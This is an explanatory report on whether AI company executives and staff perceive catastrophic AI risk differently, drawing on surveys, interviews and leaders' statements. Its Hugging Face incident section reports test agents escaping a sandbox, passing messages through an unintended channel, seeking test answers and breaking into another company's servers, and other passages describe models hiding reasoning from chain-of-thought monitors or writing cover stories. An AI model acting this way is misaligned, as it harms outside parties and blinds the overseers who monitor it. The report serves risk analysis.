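# Do AI company executives and employees see AI risk differently?

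## The groups compared, and what it means to perceive a risk differently

The companies that build advanced AI employ thousands of people, but only a few people decide which models to train, when to release them and which laws to support. People openly disagree about whether these decision-makers see the technology's dangers as their employees do. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, told the news site Axios that executives had lost touch with the severity of safety risks.

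Yet executives warn of the same risks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to improve its models more slowly. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. Samuel Marks, a senior researcher who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, holds the opposite view to the Axios sources. He wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

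These claims do not strictly contradict each other. An executive may think a catastrophe is quite likely and still look careless to an employee who wants a different policy or would accept less risk. The answer depends largely on who counts as an executive or an employee, and on what "seeing the risk differently" means.

### Who the groups are

Executives run a company day to day. They include the chief executive, the chief scientist and any founders in senior posts. The directors on the board appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they have legal duties to the company. Directors learn about a model's dangers mostly from executives, so their view of the risk is partly second-hand.

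Below the executives, safety staff look for dangers in the company's models and try to reduce them. Other technical staff make the models more capable, or keep the computers and products running. Many more people work in areas such as sales, law and recruitment. A much larger number work at companies that only use AI, such as a bank that buys access to another company's model. When managers and staff at the bank disagree about "AI risk", they are more likely to be thinking of errors, confidential data or jobs than of human extinction, so their survey answers are weak evidence of how people at OpenAI or Anthropic see AI risk.

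Employees within one frontier company differ in their influence and in how safely they can disagree in public. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small set of elite researchers whose pay packages can reach hundreds of millions of dollars and whose skills are so scarce that they can publicly defy company strategy. Curi judged some of them nearly as influential in the AI safety debate as the chief executives. A junior engineer at the same company lacks that protection and may hold the same opinion without ever voicing it.

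Staff also differ from company to company. Jacob Coxon, who did research on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but had locked themselves into a race to get there first. This is one person's impression of two workplaces, but there is a plausible mechanism behind it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. If so, high concern among its staff partly reflects who applied for the jobs. This is a selection effect, meaning that the people observed are not typical of the group one wants to know about.

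Executives also disagree with one another. The day after the Axios report on staff fears, Amodei accused the leaders of rival companies of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

The line between executives and staff is blurred among senior technical people. Pachocki is an executive who also does technical work. He recalls spending a night at the office in mid-2023, trying to take in the first results that convinced his team it could scale up reasoning models. Marks and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, both run teams, but neither is a company executive. Counting Pachocki as an executive rather than a researcher makes the executives look more worried and better informed, and there are so few executives that reclassifying one person can change the result.

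### What the danger is

Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* sorts expert worries into two broad kinds. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make a biological agent, or they could lose control of the AI itself.

The term p(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability a person assigns to such an outcome. People who use it do not all mean the same event by "doom". Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who picture the same future can therefore give different numbers if one counts a world of living but powerless humans as doom and the other does not. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has given a figure of his own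 but has also said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Much of the recent alarm concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each generation of models helps to build the next, progress can speed up while the people who check the models work no faster. Amodei wrote that this began across the industry in roughly the summer of 2026 and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Pachocki strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

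Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Companies rely heavily on reading these steps to know whether a model is behaving badly. Pachocki explained that OpenAI rewards the model for the outcome and tries not to reward or punish the steps themselves. Training then gives the model no direct incentive to leave a bad plan out of the steps, and a monitoring program that reads them can raise an alarm before the plan goes far.

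Pachocki gave three reasons why the method is getting weaker: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. The unnamed sources in Mills's article on staff fears went further, describing internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". On this technical point, at least, the executive's signed essay and the anonymous accounts broadly agree.

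### The Hugging Face incident

Both executives and staff keep returning to a 2026 event that made these worries concrete. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests ran in a closed environment without direct internet access, and with weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. AI agents, which are models working through a task over many steps on their own, got out of that environment. They passed messages to one another through a shared system not intended for that purpose and searched for the answers to the test. In the process, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and obtained some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release accounted for most of the activity.

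Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* placed the escape in August, but OpenAI's own timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts it in July. Agents reached outside services on July 9, found login credentials for Hugging Face on July 10 and spread through its systems over the next two days. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, traced the connection on July 20 and disclosed its models' role on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). It published fuller findings on August 26.

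People in one company can see a risk differently simply because some of them lack information, even if their values and temperaments are the same. In that account, an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access, as early as late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know the message board existed and did not understand how much the agents' communication mattered. The monitors that read chains of thought were not running on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

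OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Amodei gave it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. In public, the leaders of both companies treated the incident as serious, but their statements don't show whether they drew the same practical lesson from it as their engineers.

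### Five ways to differ about a risk

Asking whether executives and staff perceive risk differently can mean asking how likely they think a harm is, which harms worry them most, what they want done, how much danger they would accept, or whether they say what they believe. Answering one of these questions rarely answers another.

A *risk estimate* is how likely a person thinks a given harm is. These estimates are harder to compare than they seem, because each rests on an assumption about how people will behave. Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that developing it carries a fixed chance of disaster. If an engineer imagines the present race continuing, and a chief executive imagines every company adopting good safeguards, they may give very different probabilities without disagreeing about any technical fact.

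People can also agree on the chance of a catastrophe but rank the dangers differently. This *ranking of concerns* often has more influence than the estimate on what a person wants. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". A person with that ranking will resist a slowdown even after conceding that AI could escape human control. Amodei worries about both dangers. He calls for a slower pace and also warns against letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

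*Policy preference* is what a person wants companies and governments to do. "Slow down" covers several proposals. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues instead for pacing, or controlling the speed of development without stopping it. Some employees would stop training new models altogether, and more than 1,300 signed a July letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking for the means to slow automated AI development. A person may also want one thing for everyone and another for their own company while its rivals carry on. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but in the same passage he declined to endorse a great acceleration as the right collective choice. A colleague who wants OpenAI to hold back alone may disagree with him only about strategy.

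A person's *risk tolerance* is the highest probability of a harm that they would accept for a given benefit. Two people can both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent and still disagree about whether to go ahead. One might accept a chance of up to 15 percent to cure most major diseases, while the other would accept no more than 1 percent.

Continuing to build AI is weak evidence of a high tolerance for risk. Amodei's case for Anthropic is that a careful company can lower the overall risk compared with a world in which it does not exist. The argument holds if the chance of catastrophe is lower with Anthropic in the race than without it, even if both chances are high. Someone with a very low tolerance for risk could accept this argument, and so could someone who simply wants to win. The main question is whether Anthropic's presence does lower the chance of catastrophe, since a leading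 company also pushes its competitors to move faster, a tension that Amodei acknowledges.

The last difference is between what people say in public and what they believe. In the heading of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. Leaders have motives to play danger down, because it frightens customers and investors, and perhaps also to play it up; ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what they stand to gain by warning about their own systems. Alex Bores, a member of the New York state legislature, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. Such lobbying is good evidence of what a company wants from the law, but poorer evidence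 of what its executives think will happen, because a person can sincerely fear AI and sincerely dislike a particular bill. Actions that involve a sacrifice are somewhat better evidence of belief than words. One example is the delay to a training run that Amodei revealed on November 30, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Coxon's resignation shows that people can agree on one of the five and differ on another. Coxon left Anthropic saying that the companies were gambling with people's lives and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. But Hubinger stayed, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best even though it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. They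 roughly agree on how grave the risk is but differ on what to do about it. Staff and management may differ in the same way. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". A personal blog is a weak source for a chief executive's views, though the remark fits what Amodei has published.

### What evidence there is

In essays and on-the-record interviews, executives give their views in their own words, but they know that investors, regulators and possible recruits will read what they say. People speak more freely in confidential interviews, but nobody outside the newsroom can judge how typical they are. The Axios account of staff fears drew on more than two dozen sources, while the companies have thousands of employees, and some of the sources worked elsewhere.

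A petition shows how many staff were willing to sign it, but not whether the others disagreed, were afraid or did not bother. People who resign in protest give up their jobs, so they are probably sincere, but they are also likely to be unhappier with the company than those who stay. Leaks can reveal what a company says in private, though the leaker chooses what outsiders see. Leakers also take a risk, which became clearer in October 2026 when OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

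Public companies must describe their risks in filings with the securities regulator, where false statements have legal consequences. Lawyers write these filings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they tend to list every conceivable danger and seldom say how likely the executives think each one is.

Surveys come closest to a fair comparison because everyone answers the same question and can usually do so anonymously. But no known survey has put the same questions about catastrophic risk to both the executives and the employees of frontier companies. In 2022, for example, the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers about the chance of human extinction, but they are a much broader group than the staff of those companies.

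## How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

The best-known figure in arguments about AI risk is 5 percent, the median probability that a large group of AI researchers gave in 2023 to human extinction or something about as bad. Many of these researchers work at universities, and few have any say over what a frontier company does. Their answers still show how people with technical knowledge judge the risk, and how much the result depends on who answers and exactly what they are asked.

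### The 5 percent figure

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. They ran the survey from October 5 to 24, 2023, and paid participants. About 15 percent of the people they contacted took part. The journal version came out in October 2025, two years after they collected the opinions.

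In one question, participants gave the probability that AI progress would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later study that adapted the question.

The mean is far above the median because most answers are low and a few are much higher. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 65 percent. The median is the middle answer, 5 percent. The mean is the total divided by nine, which is 16 percent. If the most worried researcher says 95 percent instead of 65, the mean rises above 19 percent and the median stays at 5. Because no probability can be below zero, answers can be much further above a low median than below it, and the high ones pull the mean up.

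The median better describes a typical researcher, and the gap between the mean and the median is a sign that a minority is very worried. The choice between them matters even more for small groups. If one of ten executives changes an answer from 5 to 95 percent, the group's mean rises by nine percentage points.

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three versions of the extinction question. In one version, the cause was humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. The median answer to that version was 10 percent, twice the median for the general version. Taken literally, these medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity and so cannot be more likely than all the ways combined.

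The doubling reflects a small difference in answers. In the general version, 47 percent of participants gave a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 51 percent in the loss-of-control version. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, that four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent. Chance alone could produce a difference that size between two random groups this large. Comparing the medians of other groups, such as staff and executives, could also make a small difference look large.

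All participants also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent. One would expect a higher figure than before, since this question assumes that very powerful AI will arrive. Perhaps participants gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign some to the good ones.

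Most participants (68 percent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. So an engineer who is excited about AI and works hard to improve it may also think it has a real chance of killing everyone.

Grace and colleagues found that participants' seniority had little effect on the probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome. This does not support the idea that concern rises with rank, as Samuel Marks observed at Anthropic, though seniority as a professor is different from seniority as a manager. Participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried.

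### Who answers, and when

When 85 percent of the people invited to a survey do not respond, its accuracy depends on whether they think like those who do. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility of a bias towards alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns instead that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

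Grace and colleagues tried to limit bias in who responded by revealing little about the survey's content before people agreed to take it. They looked for signs of such bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Only about 10 percent of participants said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so the sample was not made up mainly of advocates on the issue.

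Selection effects can be large. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the same question. The mean answer was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. The wording also differed slightly, the audience picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Still, people who attend an event about extinction are likely to be unusually worried about it. The same caution applies to a meeting of concerned employees inside a company.

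The 5 percent figure dates from 2023, before the Hugging Face incident and all of the recent alarm about recursive self-improvement. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. AI Impacts, which runs the survey series, had not posted them on its blog by January 2026, and no later wave is known.

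### Why 3 percent and 5 percent do not conflict

A second large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), reports that only about 3 percent of AI researchers worry most about existential risk, which seems at first to contradict the first survey. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue that researchers see AI as a much more normal technology than the public debate suggests.

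The team, at University College London, invited 99,516 people chosen at random from authors who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020. The survey was open from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and received 4,260 usable responses. The team offered no payment. Of the participants, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23 percent in industry or the public sector.

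Participants answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The researchers sorted 3,718 answers into categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk was at 3.4 percent.

This figure is a share of people, while the 5 percent in the other survey is a probability, so neither can be worked out from the other. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 percent but worry most about misinformation because they consider it certain, the median probability is 5 percent and nobody names extinction as their main worry. If instead three of them are almost sure that AI will kill everyone and the other 97 think it impossible, 3 percent name extinction and the median probability is zero.

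The two surveys agree fairly well where they overlap. Grace and colleagues, whose survey produced the 5 percent figure, also asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The most widely shared worry was an everyday one, the spread of false information, which 86 percent of participants said deserved substantial or extreme concern. People reasonably worry about harms that are already happening, even if they think a much worse one is possible.

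The 3 percent also depends on how the categories were defined. "Alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) were separate categories. Adding both to existential risk gives 8.4 percent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. An answer about terrorists using AI to make a virus would probably count as malicious use instead. So the share of researchers whose main worry is some kind of AI catastrophe is probably higher than 3 percent, though still small.

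O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. They also point out that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. The objection has some force, since few people have a ready estimate of the chance of extinction. But an open-ended question about a person's single greatest worry cannot distinguish someone who dismisses extinction from someone who thinks it 10 percent likely but worries more about unemployment.

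In this survey, researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype as a worry (7 percent against 4 percent) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9 percent against 7 percent). They also agreed more often that the public worries too much about AI's risks. O'Donovan and colleagues do not list a similar gap for existential risk or give separate figures for each sector on it. Most AI researchers in industry do not work at a frontier company, so even a clear result for firms would be a poor guide to opinion at OpenAI or Anthropic.

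Researchers' expectations about what AI will become made more difference. About 5 percent of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think so. AGI usually means AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work, but the survey did not define it. If frontier companies mainly attract people who believe AGI is coming, their staff would probably be more worried than this sample, whatever they think about the dangers of any particular system.

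### Researchers inside the frontier companies

Interviews give a closer view of these staff, but from a very small sample. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the participants were anonymous.

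The subject was recursive self-improvement and whether it could lead to an "intelligence explosion", an ever faster process that no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Many of them thought it would make other dangers worse. One frontier researcher called it a "superset worry" because it would improve every capability at once. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could learn to understand or control it.

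Twenty out of 25 is a high proportion, but the sample partly explains it. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had written papers on self-improving AI or attended workshops about it. Ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. Field and colleagues also looked for people who disagreed, but someone who thinks the subject is silly has little reason to spend an hour discussing it. The result also records which risks participants judged serious, without any probabilities.

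Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving existing methods. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more sceptical about explosive growth. There were exceptions, including one frontier researcher who expected gradual change and objected to the picture of AI suddenly taking off one day.

Participants suggested several reasons for the divide. A former frontier researcher said that people inside the companies had seen confident predictions of failure turn out wrong every couple of years. Others pointed out that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for these companies, which is another selection effect. Sceptics added that companies have a motive to exaggerate what their systems will do, because they have investors to impress. Academics face the opposite pressure. One PhD student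 said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could earn someone a reputation as a "crackpot".

These reasons also apply to executives. They see unreleased results, many founded or joined their companies because they believed in powerful AI, and they deal with investors more than engineers do. If these reasons are right, executives' views should be closer to those of their own researchers than either group's views are to a typical professor's. This is a guess, because every employee of a frontier AI company in the study was a research scientist.

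Two of them, however, described their leaders. One was impressed that "the leaders are aware of these worries and talk openly about them", and said they encouraged staff to think about the subject. The other agreed that leaders supported such discussions. These remarks count against the idea that executives fail to notice the danger, but they come from only two people and date from a year before several employees complained to Axios that executives had lost touch with it.

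A few frontier researchers have estimated the risk under their own names. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, believes there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a similar figure. Both estimates are above the median in the 2023 survey but not unusual, since 47 percent of the researchers who answered the general version of its extinction question also gave at least 10 percent. Nanda and Hubinger also chose to speak publicly, and colleagues who put the risk at 1 percent have less reason to do so.

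### What counts as a catastrophe

Two studies from 2026 define the harm more precisely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Participants in a Delphi study give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading one another's reasons. This helps remove disagreements that come only from misunderstanding a definition, and it reduces the influence of famous participants.

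The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Among the five most severe risks, the highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The figure for competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems was 16.6 percent. With practical safeguards in place, five risks were still above 10 percent.

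A catastrophe here could be much less severe than extinction, so these numbers are less alarming than they look beside a 5 percent chance of extinction with no time limit. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count. A cyberattack that shut down the banking system for a few weeks and killed nobody could qualify. The risks also overlap, so adding the 24 probabilities together would be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues reported averages across the panel, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards.

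The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used a much stricter definition of catastrophe. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) for forecasts. In the wave that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, a catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or more than 800 million people, would be dead by the end of it.

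In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts gave separate estimates for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe of this size by each date.

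| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk by 2050 and by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one. Forecasters on both sides explained that fast progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed more about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten people into taking precautions.

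The table also shows how two people can give different probabilities of catastrophe while agreeing about how dangerous AI would be at each speed of progress. Suppose both accept the figures for 2100, which are 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow, and ignore any speed in between. The first thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely, which gives an overall risk of 3.6 percent (a fifth of 10 percent plus four fifths of 2 percent). The second thinks it is 90 percent likely, which gives 9.2 percent. Different expectations about speed could also explain a gap between executives and staff, or between a frontier company and a university.

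Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. In a 2025 round of the same panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. An expert who now expects faster progress than before might well give a higher risk, without changing their mind about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

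LEAP includes industry leaders as well as AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), so it may already have some answers from people who run AI companies. However, the published summary of the 2026 catastrophe forecasts combines all the experts without separating them by employer or rank. Saeri and colleagues also report only combined answers for their panel.

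### Whether researchers want to slow down

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe don't necessarily want its progress to slow. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked participants which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about losing a race. The typical participant saw a 5 percent chance of extinction, yet 39 percent wanted faster progress, 27 percent preferred the current speed and 35 percent wanted slower progress.

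More recent news points the other way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on November 7 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. As far as is known, the survey's organisers have not published it, so the figure deserves less weight than results whose sample and wording anyone can check. It also doesn't show a rise from 35 percent, because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general and the new one was about the frontier. A person may want the leading companies to slow down and everyone else to carry on.

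Unlike participants in the 2023 survey, an executive deciding for one company cannot assume that rivals will slow down too. If staff are surveyed about the whole industry and a journalist asks the chief executive about one company, their answers may differ even if they agree completely.

### The survey that would settle it

None of these studies separates out executives, and only the interviews separate out frontier company staff, with a sample of seven. To show whether executives and employees see the risk differently, a survey would have to cover every rank at the same companies in the same few weeks, since an event like the Hugging Face incident might change everyone's estimates at once.

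All participants would need the same definition of the harm and the same deadline, for example the death of more than 10 percent of humanity by 2050. They should give one estimate assuming the present race continues and another assuming all leading companies adopt strict safeguards. Otherwise an engineer and an executive might be picturing different futures. An open question about their greatest worry would show how they rank the dangers. It would also help to ask staff to guess their executives' median answer, and executives to guess their staff's, because each group may be wrong about what the other believes.

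The organisers would have to separate safety staff from other employees. Suppose safety staff make up a tenth of a company and put the risk at 25 percent on average, while everyone else puts it at 5 percent. The true average for the company is 7 percent. If safety staff are keener to respond and supply half of the answers, the survey average will be 15 percent, about twice the true one. The organisers could correct for this if they knew each person's type of job.

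Executives are harder to reach than employees. If five frontier companies had ten executives each, only seven or eight of the 50 would answer at the 2023 survey's 15 percent response rate, and those few might be the most worried or the most eager to reassure. The survey would need almost all 50 to take part, but executives may be reluctant if colleagues or reporters could recognise their answers from their job titles. An independent body could hold the individual responses and publish only combined results for all five companies. That would hide any differences between companies, such as between Anthropic's leaders and Meta's, but executives might have less reason to give the answers their investors want.

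## What AI company leaders say in public and in private

Without such a survey, the best evidence of executives' views comes from interviews, essays and a few private messages that later became public. Some executives have talked about catastrophe for more than a decade, but few have given a numerical probability for it.

### Leaders who give a number

In October 2023, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that there was a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on September 17, 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, he again gave 10 to 25 percent, this time for the collapse of civilisation,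 according to the summary in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He added that Anthropic's actions lowered the probability more than they raised it.

These figures are rough. The 25 and 75 percent in the 2025 answer add up to 100, which leaves no chance of a mediocre outcome. "Really, really badly" and "collapse" may not refer to the same event, and neither figure has a time frame.

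The range may have stayed the same because it has no deadline. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been three years earlier. He could think the danger is closer without thinking it more likely in the long run. The June interview came before the Hugging Face incident and the summer acceleration that alarmed him in September, so his estimate may be higher now.

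Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put his p(doom) as high as 20 percent. After releasing the Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good, but that if it were not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". The remark is better evidence of his attitude to the risk than of its size. The software developer Ronacher (2026) noted in *P(doom)* that both Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed pacing in September 2026.

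Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave one of the earliest estimates. In a 2011 written interview on the forum LessWrong, he put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said nobody had a good estimate. That range is wide enough to include both Amodei's figures and the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey of researchers.

### Leaders who avoid numbers or reject the worry

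Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has kept to a middle position. In 2018 he described himself as "in the middle" on existential risk, according to AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a collection of dated quotations. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the chance of doom was not zero and probably not negligible, but that putting a number on it would imply more precision than anyone has. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said a somewhat slower pace would help society get AI right.

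His superior, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, was similarly vague in 2025. He said he was optimistic, but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

Altman's tone has changed more. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, he said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", though accidental misuse worried him more in the short term. That May he, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

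Altman sounded more cheerful after 2023. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* was mostly about the abundance AI would bring, but it also called for solving alignment. That summer, Fortune (2025) contrasted Amodei's gloomier outlook with the optimism of Altman and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

By September 2026 Altman was again among the OpenAI leaders warning that AI was entering a scary phase (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He then agreed with Amodei about the need to slow down and hinted at a pact among the leading companies (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, so he may have been responding to evidence each time. He may also have been adjusting to what his audience wanted to hear, and his public statements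 alone can't show which.

Huang rejects the worry. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei angrily denied wanting to control the industry. In January 2026 Huang told the podcast No Priors that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. Axios reported that in September he was openly talking about the arrival of AGI, so his calm does not seem to come from expecting AI to stay weak.

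Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2018 that the desire to take over the world has nothing to do with intelligence, so a very intelligent machine would not automatically want power. In 2023 he called the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown". The same year, Geoffrey Hinton argued that a machine might seek control without any such desire, because more control would help it reach whatever goal people gave it. LeCun and Hinton disagree more about what an intelligent system will do to reach its goals than about how intelligent AI will become.

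### Pachocki's argument in "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out a technical case for worry in his essay of September 6, 2026, but gave no probability. He wrote that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step using an enormous amount of computing power, which produces a system whose overall behaviour they cannot fully explain. He argued that AI can become very dangerous if it surpasses people at enough things, even if it doesn't surpass them at everything.

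Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. A goal-aligned model tries to accomplish the task it has been given. A value-aligned model also acts on good principles when its instructions conflict, when the situation is new and when it believes that no human is supervising it. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. It is hard to achieve because the model must generalise from the situations it was trained on to very different ones.

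He described two training methods and a weakness in each. Developers can reward a model for behaving well while it works on tasks, but the model may not apply the lesson elsewhere. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. Developers can also steer a model towards imitating the well-behaved characters in the text it first learned from. If they then train it hard on difficult goals, it may learn to distort its decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

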